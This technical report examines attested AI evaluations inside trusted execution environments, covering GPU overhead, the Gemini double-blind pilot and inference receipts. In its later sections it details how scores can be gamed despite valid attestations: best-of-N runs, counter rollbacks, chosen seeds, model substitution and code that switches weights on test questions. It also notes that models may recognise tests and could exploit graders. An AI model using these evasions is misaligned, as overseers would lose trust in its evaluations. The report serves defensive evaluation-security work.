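As Tsyrulnikov explains, a nonce shows freshness only to the party that issued it. Someone who reads the proof months later has to rely on the date of its entry in the public log, which shows that the proof existed by then but not exactly when the test took place.

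### Checking that the model in use is the audited one

Even after a sound evaluation, a customer can still receive a different model. The Inference protocol addresses this by running the public service in a TEE as well. This TEE downloads the audit's attestation from the public log and includes it in its own first report. The model owner then uploads the weights. The TEE hashes them and shuts down if the hash does not match the audited model's.

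The user checks the report, encrypts a prompt p and receives an answer x with the attestation A_(M,p→x,R), which links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is dangerous even though the model passed a safety audit, the user can show a regulator the attestation as evidence that the audit missed something.

The connection is weaker if the audit used a quantised copy. The attestation A_(M→M_q) proves that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the Cambridge tests, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% on MMLU in the TEE, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9% on a GPU. The two runs also differed in context size, so quantisation may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the copy's score may not apply to the full model that customers use. The reader can avoid the problem by insisting that the hashes in the audit and the service match.

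The check also requires the provider to offer its model through a TEE. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, two large services for using models over the internet, did not offer this through their programming interfaces, although both companies rent out TEEs. Even with a valid audit, customers of those services therefore could not confirm that the audited model was the one answering them.

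### Speed and cost of the Cambridge prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and used it to run Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, at 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, the summarising test XSum, and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on two ordinary virtual machines and a 16-bit version on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor (GPU). The times in the table are calculated from the speeds they report.

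| | TEE, 4 processor cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Time for 100,000 tokens | 15.1 hours | 13.6 hours | 7.8 hours | 8 minutes |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. At these prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's introduction gives a factor of 21.7, but that matches the ordinary four-core machine compared with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). The introduction also says the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, which is correct.

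Most of the extra cost comes from running a language model without a GPU. With the same number of cores, the TEE was only about 10% slower than the ordinary machine. It cost roughly twice as much because a Nitro enclave takes its cores from a larger rented machine, and the customer pays for all of that machine's cores. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with its own TEE could reduce the overhead to about a factor of five. For a short multiple-choice test, even the prototype would cost little, and the waiting time would matter more.

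### Receipts that other people's software can read

The systems above each produce their own kind of proof, so a reader needs different software to check each one. Two proposals from 2026 aim for a common format. The first is Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft has a single author, has not been adopted as a standard, and expires in January 2027 unless someone renews it.

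A receipt covers one model answer. It contains hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation report, as well as the measurements and a timestamp. The TEE signs it with a key that the attestation report should also contain. Tsyrulnikov distinguishes checking the receipt alone, which leaves much unverified, from checking it together with the attestation report, and requires the checking software to state which check it did.

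| Question | What a valid receipt shows by itself | What else the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answer come from a TEE? | Someone with the signing key made the receipt | An attestation report that contains this key, with acceptable measurements |
| Did this model give this answer? | The signing software recorded these hashes | Confidence that the measured software hashes the files it actually uses |
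| When did it happen? | The time on the TEE's own clock | A nonce from the reader, or an outside time-stamp |
| Was the GPU protected? | Nothing, because the receipt covers only the main processor | The GPU's own attestation |
| Are these all the answers? | Nothing | An outside record of what the run should contain |
| Is the score correct? | Nothing, because the receipt has no field for a score | A signed statement that covers the grader and the result |

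The first row applies to signed records generally. Another IETF draft, on records of automated decisions, also notes that a signature shows which key signed a record but not what software was using the key.

Even the full check can miss a wrong harness if the reader accepts every receipt that Tsyrulnikov's format permits. In the earlier TDX example, the only mismatch was in RTMR2, the register that held the harness's measurement. The format makes that register optional, so the operator could omit it and all the remaining measurements would match. Tsyrulnikov tells readers who want proof of a particular program to reject any receipt without the register that identifies it.

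The second proposal, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), has more industrial support. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance. TRACE records which model an AI agent used, on what hardware, under which policy and with which tools. The sample record in TRACE (2026), the developer preview, includes a hash of the weights, the TEE's measurement, a hash of the agent's tool calls and a link to a public log. It has no fields for test questions, a scoring rule or a score. An evaluator could use such a record to identify the agent and the machine, but would still need the signed statement from step 8 to prove the result.

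## Running large proprietary models, and what it costs

Most of the extra cost of the Cambridge prototype came from running a small model without a GPU. Companies run their large models on GPUs, often several at once, so an evaluation of such a model needs a TEE that extends to the GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues' report on a small 2024 trial, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Two years later, outside evaluators used an H100 to test a proprietary Google model on secret questions.

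### Extending a TEE to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine protects only the main processor and its memory. The GPU is a separate device with its own memory, and it normally reads and writes the virtual machine's memory directly. A TEE has to block that access, because a host could otherwise attach its own device to read the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists two ways to include an AI accelerator: building protection into the accelerator, or bridging to it from the processor's TEE. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have built-in protection, which the company calls confidential mode.

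In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory. The processor and GPU agree on a key, then encrypt everything they send each other. The sender puts each encrypted message in a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that the host can read, and the receiver collects and decrypts it. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) name the cipher as AES-256-GCM, which also lets the receiver detect changes to a message. If the host alters the bytes that carry the model's answer to question 212, the receiver should reject the message instead of passing the altered answer, C, to the grader.

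When a model is too large for one GPU, the operator splits it across several, which exchange partial results many times per token. The protection of these links depends on the GPU generation, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, send this data unencrypted, although the hardware isolates the group of GPUs from everything else. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt it, which NVIDIA supports for up to eight GPUs. The difference matters mainly if an attacker has physical access to the machine.

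The GPU also needs its own attestation report, because the processor's report doesn't show whether confidential mode is on. Schambach and colleagues describe the check on a Hopper GPU:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report that contains the nonce and its measurements. It signs the report with a key that it created when it started, and a permanent key in the chip vouches for that one.
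3. The software follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares every measurement with them.

A match shows that the GPU is genuine and is running known firmware in confidential mode. It doesn't identify the model, so the harness still has to hash the weights. The checking software runs in the virtual machine, where a malicious program could accept any GPU, so the evaluator has to verify the processor's report first.

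NVIDIA offers a service that checks both reports together before anyone releases a key. This is convenient, but the evaluator then trusts NVIDIA both to make the GPU and to check its report. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system, built on Intel TDX and the H100, that combines the two attestations but lets users verify each maker's part separately. The system adds less than 10% to the time the GPU spends processing a request, on top of the hardware's overhead.

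None of this keeps out someone with permission to enter the virtual machine. Large GPU installations often use Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many machines. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most powerful user. In their system, EnclaveX, a program receives its decryption keys only after passing its own attestation, and the operating system can't dump the program's memory. An evaluator should ask who holds such administrator rights, because an attestation report can be valid even when someone has them.

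### Why the overhead gathers between processor and GPU

Data stay readable inside the GPU, so calculations there run at full speed. Verma and Drean timed each kind of operation separately and found that almost all the slowdown comes from communication. They work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing, but several of their measurements are unflattering to the company.

The CPU directs the GPU by sending commands, and generating a single token can take hundreds or thousands of them. On a Blackwell B300, issuing a command took 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it. If a program sent 500 commands one by one for each token, protection would add about 9 milliseconds per token (500 × 18.6 microseconds).

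A technique called CUDA Graphs avoids most of this. The program records the sequence of commands once, and the GPU replays it on a single command. Turning CUDA Graphs off in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

Returning results is also slow. After generating a token, the GPU sends it back to the processor, which needs it to plan the next step. An unprotected program keeps working during this small copy, but in confidential mode the copy can make the program wait, leaving the GPU idle. *The Serialized Bridge*, a paper from Phala, another confidential-computing company, examines this problem on Blackwell GPUs. By default, vLLM tries to overlap the copy with preparations for the next token. Phala found that this shortened each step by about 3 milliseconds without protection but lengthened it by about 4 milliseconds with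 protection. Moving the copy to a separate thread, so that the main program didn't have to wait, recovered up to 92% of the lost performance.

Bulk transfers also slow down. On the B300, Verma and Drean measured 55.7 gigabytes per second for the usual fast method with confidential mode off, and 4 to 11 with it on. A method that is normally slower fell only from 19.2 to 15.0, which makes it the better choice in confidential mode. At these speeds, loading a terabyte of weights over one link would take 18 seconds with confidential mode off. With it on, loading would take a little over a minute by the better method and up to four minutes by the worse one. An evaluation incurs this delay only once, when it starts.

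Encryption generally explains the slowdowns in confidential mode, but not the slower exchanges between GPUs. Each exchange took about 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on Hopper, even though Hopper doesn't encrypt data on these links. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to bookkeeping in NVIDIA's closed firmware. Blackwell also removes the switch that connects the GPUs from the trusted computing base. This improves security, but it slows models that span several GPUs because the switch can no longer add up the GPUs' partial results, as it can on Hopper.

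### How much speed a run loses

Published figures for the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 100%, partly because they measure different things. If each token takes twice as long, the delay rises by 100% but throughput (tokens per second) falls by 50%. The table therefore gives only lost throughput. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early Hopper study included in the table, describes its result simply as overhead.

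| Measured by | Hardware and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Hopper GPUs, several models | Under 7% in typical use, close to zero for large models |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama-3.1-8B | 63% with one request at a time, 35% with 64 |
| Verma and Drean | One H200, Llama models | 8% for 8 billion parameters, 1% for 70 billion |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Kimi K2.6, standard vLLM | 48% with one short request, 30% with 32 long ones |
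| *The Serialized Bridge* | Blackwell GPUs | 13% to 27%, or under 10% after software changes |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0% to 7.5% |

NVIDIA's figures come from tests of its own product with favourable software, a version of the SGLang program modified specifically for confidential mode. Verma and Drean measured much higher losses on Blackwell using vLLM without such changes, so the two results are compatible. When they used software adapted by NVIDIA, they also saw the delay per token rise by as little as 1%. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) likewise found losses in the low single digits on B200 GPUs when the system was configured correctly.

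The two H200 results for 8-billion-parameter models are harder to reconcile. Schambach and colleagues lost at least 35%, while Verma and Drean lost 8%. They used different software and settings, but nobody has shown which difference matters, so a "typical" overhead figure won't help much in planning a run. There is also little independent evidence, because NVIDIA, Tinfoil and Phala all sell this technology, and two of the EnclaveX paper's authors work at Scontain, the company behind the software it uses. Verma and Drean generally made only one run per setting, so small differences in their figures could be due to chance.

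The evaluator can reduce the overhead by giving the GPU more work per command, for example by sending 500 independent questions to the model in large batches. An agent that works through one long task has higher overhead because each step has to wait for the one before, although running many tasks side by side helps. If the unprotected run takes an hour, the protected run would take 65 minutes with the overhead in NVIDIA's worst result, or 115 minutes with the 48% loss in the table. Either delay is tolerable for an occasional evaluation, but a company that serves customers around the clock would need almost twice as many GPUs in the second case. The rehearsal with a mock model is a good time to measure the overhead, by running the same test with confidential mode on and off.

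### The 2024 trial and the Gemini pilot

Before the pilots, *TRUCE* (2024) proposed using a TEE to keep the model and the questions secret from each other's owners. It also proposed an alternative in which both sides trust a third party with everything. This avoids the special hardware but depends on finding such a party.

Staff from Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined tested an evaluation inside a TEE in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, as a stand-in for its own, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The evaluation ran on Microsoft's cloud, on a machine with AMD SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100. Each organisation reviewed and approved the code before it ran, and NVIDIA and Microsoft services checked the attestation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) concludes that a government body and an AI company can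 negotiate and enforce joint control over an evaluation. But the model and data were already public, so the test put neither side's secrets at risk, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would often want to hide.

The first test with real secrets followed in 2026. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and were designed to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, among other things. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own secret prompts about harmful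 content in a Singaporean context.

"Double-blind" means that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model owner collects the weights and inference code, the evaluator collects the prompts and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents a machine with a GPU TEE and starts it with OpenMined's PySyft software.
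3. Each side asks the machine for a signed hash of the software it has loaded.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark.
5. Each side uploads its real code and files, with parts of the code redacted if necessary.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
7. The machine runs the code and releases the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it.

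The redactions in steps 5 and 6 let a company hide its inference code, but the evaluator has to be sure that the hidden code won't send the prompts elsewhere. PySyft uses an allow-list that limits the hidden parts to calling basic functions from a public library, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send anything over a network, so the evaluator knows that no combination of them can either, even without seeing how the company combines them.

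The AVERI run used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a Google Cloud machine protected by Intel TDX. Software in the machine received the weights over an encrypted connection. The run showed that a company will let a proprietary model into such a system, which the 2024 trial could not show. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the system to clusters of many machines with encrypted connections. The 2024 report warns that the timing of messages between a cluster's GPUs could be a new way for information about the model to leak.

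### The pilot as protection against tampering

Keeping the prompts secret does not guarantee an accurate score, because a model owner that never sees the questions could still supply a specially tuned variant or change the responses. Trask and colleagues recognise this and say a TEE should ensure both privacy and "veracity", meaning that the machine runs the program it is supposed to run. Their general design includes strict checks for veracity, but the pilot did not fully meet them.

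| The design calls for | The pilot had | What someone has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software that outsiders can rebuild and compare | Published source code and reference values for the guest operating system, but builds that outsiders can't reproduce | Google's builds match the source |
| Each side checking the attestation itself | Google's services signing and verifying the report | Google reports the result correctly |
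| Code that both sides can inspect, apart from redactions limited by the allow-list | Some proprietary Gemini code outside both controls | That code neither leaks the prompts nor alters the responses |
| Summary results leaving the TEE | AVERI decrypting the responses and grading them | AVERI graded correctly |

The first three gaps all concern Google, which also owned the model and ran the cloud. Unlike on AWS Nitro, separate companies, Intel and NVIDIA, made the chips. But evaluators who rely on Google to verify the report can't fully benefit from that separation, because they have only Google's word for what Intel's hardware attested. The setup is still a large improvement over the public service for an evaluator worried that Google's ordinary systems might log the prompts, though it helps much less if a reader suspects Google of deliberately falsifying the test.

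The uninspected code is the most serious gap for such a reader. The Gemini software used proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have required more engineering work than the project could take on. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. Even a complete allow-list would have protected mainly the prompts. Code that uses only addition and multiplication can still detect a question about weapons and switch to a second set of weights that always refuses. To rule that out, the evaluator would have to read the code, or at least know that the same code serves customers.

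The paper doesn't describe any published hash that would link the tested weights to the model in Google's public service. It also calls the benchmark AIRR 1.0 in one place and AIRR 1.4 in another. Publishing a hash of the prompt set, with a random string added, would have let MLCommons confirm which prompts the run used without revealing them.

The grading was apparently not attested. A diagram in the paper shows summary results leaving the TEE, but according to the description of the experiment, AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff evaluated them. The paper mentions no measurement or signature covering these steps. In the Cambridge notation, an attestation of the AVERI run could link the model and the prompts to the responses, but not to the score, R.

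Grading this way makes sense because people may judge harmful content better than a program can. AVERI also has no obvious reason to raise or lower Google's score. But the secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Google can't see the responses, so it can't show that AVERI marked a harmless one as dangerous, and the public can't check either. As a simple remedy, the TEE could sign a hash of the responses before releasing them. A second group of graders, bound to secrecy, could then confirm that they had received the same responses and grade them again.

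The paper reports no scores from either evaluation and no performance measurements of its own. Its claim of "less than 5% compute overhead" cites a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, and the later measurements above show that the overhead can be far higher. Trask and colleagues also speculate that the system would halt if a model tampered with its own harness, but measurements taken at loading can't ensure this.

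The pilot is valuable evidence that two organisations can keep real secrets from each other during an evaluation. It needs at least three changes to serve as a template for tamper-resistant scoring: the evaluator should verify Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself, someone independent should inspect the inference code, and the TEE should sign the weights' hash together with the responses.

### Access to the model's internals

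The Gemini pilot tested only what the model wrote, but some evaluators also want to see how it arrived at its answers. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for signs of misalignment, argues that outside evaluators need this access because models can recognise that they are being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would get a misleadingly good score, even if nobody tampered with the run.

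Companies are reluctant to give this access because it can reveal more about the model than its answers do. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, examined how to make it secure. Farrell works at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, which has since developed the idea into a more detailed architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe it as a harness in a TEE that offers four kinds of access:

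- recording activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes
- steering, which changes some of those numbers to see how the behaviour changes
- tracking which of the model's specialised parts, called experts, handle each token
- computing input gradients, which show how sensitive an output is to each part of the input

A separate control layer limits and monitors what leaves the TEE. This is harder than in the 500-question example, where the only output was a single score, because an activation record can contain thousands of numbers for every token. That leaves far more room to smuggle out information about the weights. Steering also alters the model's activations, so the score is for a model that is not quite the one customers use. The signed statement should therefore record the steering settings along with the hash of the weights.

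*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes an architecture of this type with a standard interface for evaluators and three possible ways to divide trust between the parties. According to the paper, the underlying TEE technology is ready for use, but the evaluation layer still has to be built and tested.

Pour Demain has tested the performance of one part by running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs rented through Tinfoil's platform. It read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who report the results for Tinfoil, give an overhead of 6.7% for normal use of the model and 33.4% with vllm-lens attached. Tinfoil has an interest in showing that its platform can do this work, but the larger figure is unfavorable to it.

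Most of the increase comes from turning off CUDA Graphs, rather than from the tool's own work. The tool attaches hooks, small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer of the model runs. CUDA Graphs would skip the hooks, because a replayed recording contains only GPU commands. The tool therefore turns CUDA Graphs off, and the processor again sends every command separately through the bounce buffer. McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this by turning CUDA Graphs off without attaching the tool. They give the following times in seconds, apparently for a different model, since the overheads differ from GLM-5.1's.

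| Set-up | Without protection | With protection | Added by protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, CUDA Graphs on | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, no tool | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, with tool | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38.3% |

Almost the whole increase appears in the second row, before the tool is attached. The percentages also understate how much looking inside the model slows it down. Without any protection, switching to the tool makes the model about 3.5 times slower (1.567 / 0.445). With both the tool and protection, it is 4.9 times slower than in normal unprotected use (2.168 / 0.445). Most of that slowdown would exist on an ordinary server too, so it is not a reason to avoid a TEE. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping CUDA Graphs on for the layers without hooks, but nobody has built this yet.

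The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, so partial results travelled between the eight GPUs without encryption. A company that worries about physical access to the machine might prefer Blackwell GPUs, even though they can lose more speed.

### Legal agreements and code review

Trask and colleagues write that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluations is now coordinating legal agreements and code review, rather than hardware overhead. The claim is plausible, but the pilot's paper includes no staff hours or costs to support it. The paper lists 30 authors from five organisations, which gives a rough idea of how many people a first attempt can involve.

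The only timing comes from the 2024 trial. Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds in total, with everyone on the same call. The participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, waiting for the computer to transfer the files, run the test and return the result. That share is little guide to larger evaluations, because the trial used five rows of data and a small model, which needed almost no computation. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues said they wanted to assess that time, but they published no figure for it.

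*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a first-hand account of design work at OpenMined, describes similar difficulties. It reports that the collaboration could struggle even when the technology worked as intended. Participants were unsure who had authority over what, how the software would enforce the agreed rules, and what the technical guarantees meant. Those in the 2024 trial asked for something like the padlock in a web browser, which tells users that a connection is secure without showing them the certificates. Trask and colleagues have adopted the same goal. But a padlock would hide the details that mattered in the Gemini pilot, such as who verified the report and which code nobody had inspected, and a reader who wants to rely on a score would still need a way to see those details.

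Separating recurring costs from one-off costs helps with budgeting. The GPUs and their overhead add to the cost of every run. Lawyers have to agree on liability, publication rights and the handling of leaks, but the same two organisations could reuse most of that agreement for later tests. If the harness stays the same and only the questions change, code reviewers can rely on the approved measurement, but any new inference code needs another review. An evaluator planning several tests of one company's models therefore has another reason to keep its questions out of the image.

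*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that organisations have adopted. It is still unclear whether coordination costs will fall enough to close that gap. Singapore's institute ran its test after AVERI's, on the same model and with the same software, so comparing the staff time each test took would give a first indication. Neither the paper nor OpenMined's account of the pilots includes this comparison.

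## What a valid attestation leaves unproved

If the hardware works as its maker intends and every value in the attestation report matches its expected value, the evaluator knows that an approved harness started on a genuine chip. A signature made inside the TEE then connects that harness to the score. The score can still be misleading, because the operator may have run the test ten times and reported only the best result, something may have changed after the harness loaded, or the test itself may be poor. There are checks for most of these problems, but the hardware performs almost none of them.

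### Publishing the best of several runs

An operator can inflate a reported score without altering anything by running the test several times and publishing only the best result. The attestation for each run is still valid. If a model's true accuracy is 60% and each run draws 500 new questions from a large pool, each score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so an operator who publishes the best of ten runs can expect to report about 63.4%.

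| Number of runs | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 5 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 63.4% |
| 27 | 64.4% |
| 100 | 65.5% |
| 1,000 | 67.1% |

The gain would be smaller if every run used the same 500 questions, since only the randomness in the model's answers would then differ.

The row for 27 runs resembles a real case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), cited by Trask and colleagues, reports that one laboratory entered 27 private variants in Chatbot Arena and published the best. The parallel isn't exact, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes and the variants presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead was probably real. Testing the winner again on new questions would show how much, because the part due to luck wouldn't carry over.

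An operator needs repeated access to the questions to run an evaluation several times and report only a favorable run. If the evaluator encrypts secret questions separately for each run, it knows how many runs took place. The danger is greater when the questions are public or when a developer tests its own model. Even with secret questions, the reader has to trust the evaluator not to pick the run it prefers.

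One remedy for selective reporting is to register each run in a public log before it starts. The entry would list the hashes of the model and the harness, the number of planned runs, and the rule for combining their scores. Readers could then spot registered runs with no published result, but this only works if they also reject results from unregistered runs. The log would not record rehearsals on ordinary machines, where a model owner can try as many variants as it likes. However, a variant that scores well by luck in rehearsal gains no advantage if the owner cannot predict which questions the registered run will draw.

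The harness can also log its own launches. It would send an entry to the public log and open the questions only after receiving a signed confirmation. Existing logs may not record launches. NCC Group's (2025) review of WhatsApp's message summaries, which an AI model writes inside a TEE, describes a log in which the internet company Cloudflare records signed TEE images and hashes of prompts. A log of images would have one entry for the harness whether the operator launched it once or ten times.

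### Rolling back the run counter

A harness could number its runs and save the number on disk, encrypted so that only the same harness can read it. The host can defeat this by copying the disk before the first run and restoring the copy before the second. The old file still decrypts correctly because the harness wrote it, so the harness numbers the second run as run 1.

A valid attestation does not prove state continuity, which *Chimera* (2026) defines as the requirement that a program resume after an interruption in the same state as before. A rollback attack violates this requirement by returning the program to an earlier state. *Chimera* gives the example of a computer that votes on behalf of a group of servers. After a rollback, the computer has no record of its vote and may vote again.

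A counter that only goes up can reveal the old copy. In the usual check, described in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), the program saves the counter's value with its state. When it restarts, it compares that value with the one held by a trusted component. A difference means someone may have restored an old state. But according to *CVM-Store* (2026), confidential virtual machines have no such counters, so they need a trusted party elsewhere to keep one. Work on the problem goes back at least to Memoir (2011), which *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites along with Ariadne (2016), ROTE (2017) and Nimble (2023).

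Confirming every change with the outside party would be slow, so *CVM-Store* groups changes into epochs and confirms each epoch as a whole. The host can still return the machine to the last confirmed epoch. A crash loses at most one epoch of work in the stricter mode and two in the faster mode. An evaluation harness should therefore get its run number confirmed before it opens the first question.

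Rollbacks in the middle of a run can inflate a score more than repeating the whole run. Suppose the harness saves its progress after every 100 questions and reveals the score so far. The score on one batch has a standard error of 4.9 points. An operator restores the previous save after a poor batch, draws new questions, and keeps the best of ten attempts at each of the five batches. This raises the published score by about 7.5 points on average, from 60% to 67.5%. Publishing the best of ten complete runs would take the same amount of computation but give only 63.4% on average.

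Some counters are designed to reset when a machine restarts. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American non-profit MITRE and two companies, proposes numbering the messages about a machine's condition, which is a sensible way to stop anyone from replaying an old one. The count starts again after every reboot, and the recipient has to check the machine from the beginning, so the count can't show how many times an operator has rebooted and tried again.

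For most evaluations, the simplest way to count runs is to have the evaluator's own server release the key to the questions once per registered run and keep a list of the releases. A harness that saves nothing between sessions also leaves the host no old state to restore, but a crash then loses the whole run.

### Changes after loading

Trask and colleagues speculate that the machine would halt if a model altered its harness. This conflicts with their warning about remote logins, because hardware that checked running code for changes would also stop an administrator who logged in and altered the code.

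The warning is correct for current hardware. SEV-SNP completes its measurement before the virtual machine starts and doesn't repeat it. The TDX registers that can be updated after launch change only if software in the guest measures the new code and records it. Software that a model has taken over is unlikely to do so. If the evaluator asked for a second report after the run, it would probably receive the same measurements with another valid signature.

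If the harness is on a disk whose blocks the kernel compares with a measured hash, the kernel will reject an altered block when it next reads that block. This check doesn't apply to a program that has already started, because that program is in memory.

Runtime measurement is meant to fill the gap that attestation leaves. In the framework by Spina and colleagues, software inside the TEE inspects the running system at regular intervals, by default every 60 seconds. It hashes important kernel tables, lists loaded kernel modules, and looks for unexpected programs and network connections. If a check fails, a key server can withdraw the keys the harness needs. Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a machine that fails a check instead of repairing it.

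This would probably catch the administrator, because a remote login starts programs that aren't on the expected list. It might also catch an agent that opens a forbidden connection. But Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses attacks that change only data, such as a flag that says whether a user is an administrator. Changing a mark from wrong to right in memory is such an attack. They also warn that the method may miss scripts that a program loads while running, which matters because many evaluation harnesses are written in Python. And a change that someone makes and reverses within a minute could fall between two inspections.

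*EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) records what enters the program instead of inspecting the program itself. The researchers reason that attacks that corrupt a program's memory begin with data the user didn't intend to send. A more privileged part of the TEE hashes every outside input in order, and the user compares the result with the hash that the intended inputs should give. In tests on small models, this added 0.47% to the running time when training a version of GPT-2 and 0.53% to 18.30% when running two image-recognition networks, depending on the batch size.

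The comparison works only if the person checking knows all the inputs. That excludes many online services but suits a fixed list of 500 questions, although the model owner would have to account for the weights. The comparison doesn't suit a test of whether a model attacks its own harness. Huang and colleagues treat faults triggered by legitimate inputs as a matter of reliability, not security. If the model's answer to an approved question exploited a bug in the grader, every outside input would still match. Neither method replaces keeping the grader where the agent's code can't reach it.

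### Settings, clocks and random seeds

A program can match the approved version exactly and still behave differently because of something it reads after being measured. Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages had this flaw before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that, after the measurement, the system loaded configuration files containing environment variables, which are named settings that programs read. According to CyberInsider, an attacker could have used these variables to run malicious code without invalidating the attestation.

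CyberInsider also reports that the attestation did not cover the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. A compromised hypervisor could therefore have added malicious virtual devices. Trail of Bits found 28 issues in all, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed most of the critical ones before the launch, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

An evaluation harness might read the number of questions or the strictness of its grader from a file that the attestation doesn't cover. To catch this, the evaluator can list everything the harness reads after launch and identify the measurement or signed hash that covers each item. Any item without one should be built into the image or included in the signed result.

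A valid attestation does not prove that the virtual machine's clock is right. The machine often gets the date from its host or over a network that the host controls. A host that sets the clock back could make the harness accept an expired certificate or sign a false date. The evaluator can limit the error without trusting the clock, because the signature must come after the evaluator's nonce and before its entry in the public log.

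A random seed chosen by the operator is more dangerous than a wrong date because the seed determines which 500 questions the harness draws. If the operator has the question pool and the model, it can try 1,000 seeds on an ordinary server and supply the best one to the TEE. If the model always answers the same way, the attested score would be about 67.1% on average, and a launch counter would show only one run. The harness should therefore combine random values from the evaluator and the operator, and both should commit to their values by hash before either reveals one.

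### A model behind an API

The most important unmeasured input can be the model. Many harnesses send questions to a company's online service through an API, an interface for other programs. If only the harness runs in a TEE, the attestation can show which questions it sent, which answers it received and how it graded them. This prevents the operator from inventing answers, but it doesn't identify the model that produced them.

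Resellers weaken the link further. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) explains that commercial gateways offer many companies' models through one address, so the customer no longer knows which system handles a request. It cites measurements of silent downgrades and switches between models.

Much of the research on substitution concerns providers that save money by giving customers a cheaper model. A provider under evaluation has the opposite incentive, to answer the test with a better or more cautious model than customers get. Replacing only some of the answers can be enough to raise the score. If a model would get 60% of the questions right, and a substitute with 80% accuracy answers one in five of them, the model appears to score 64%.

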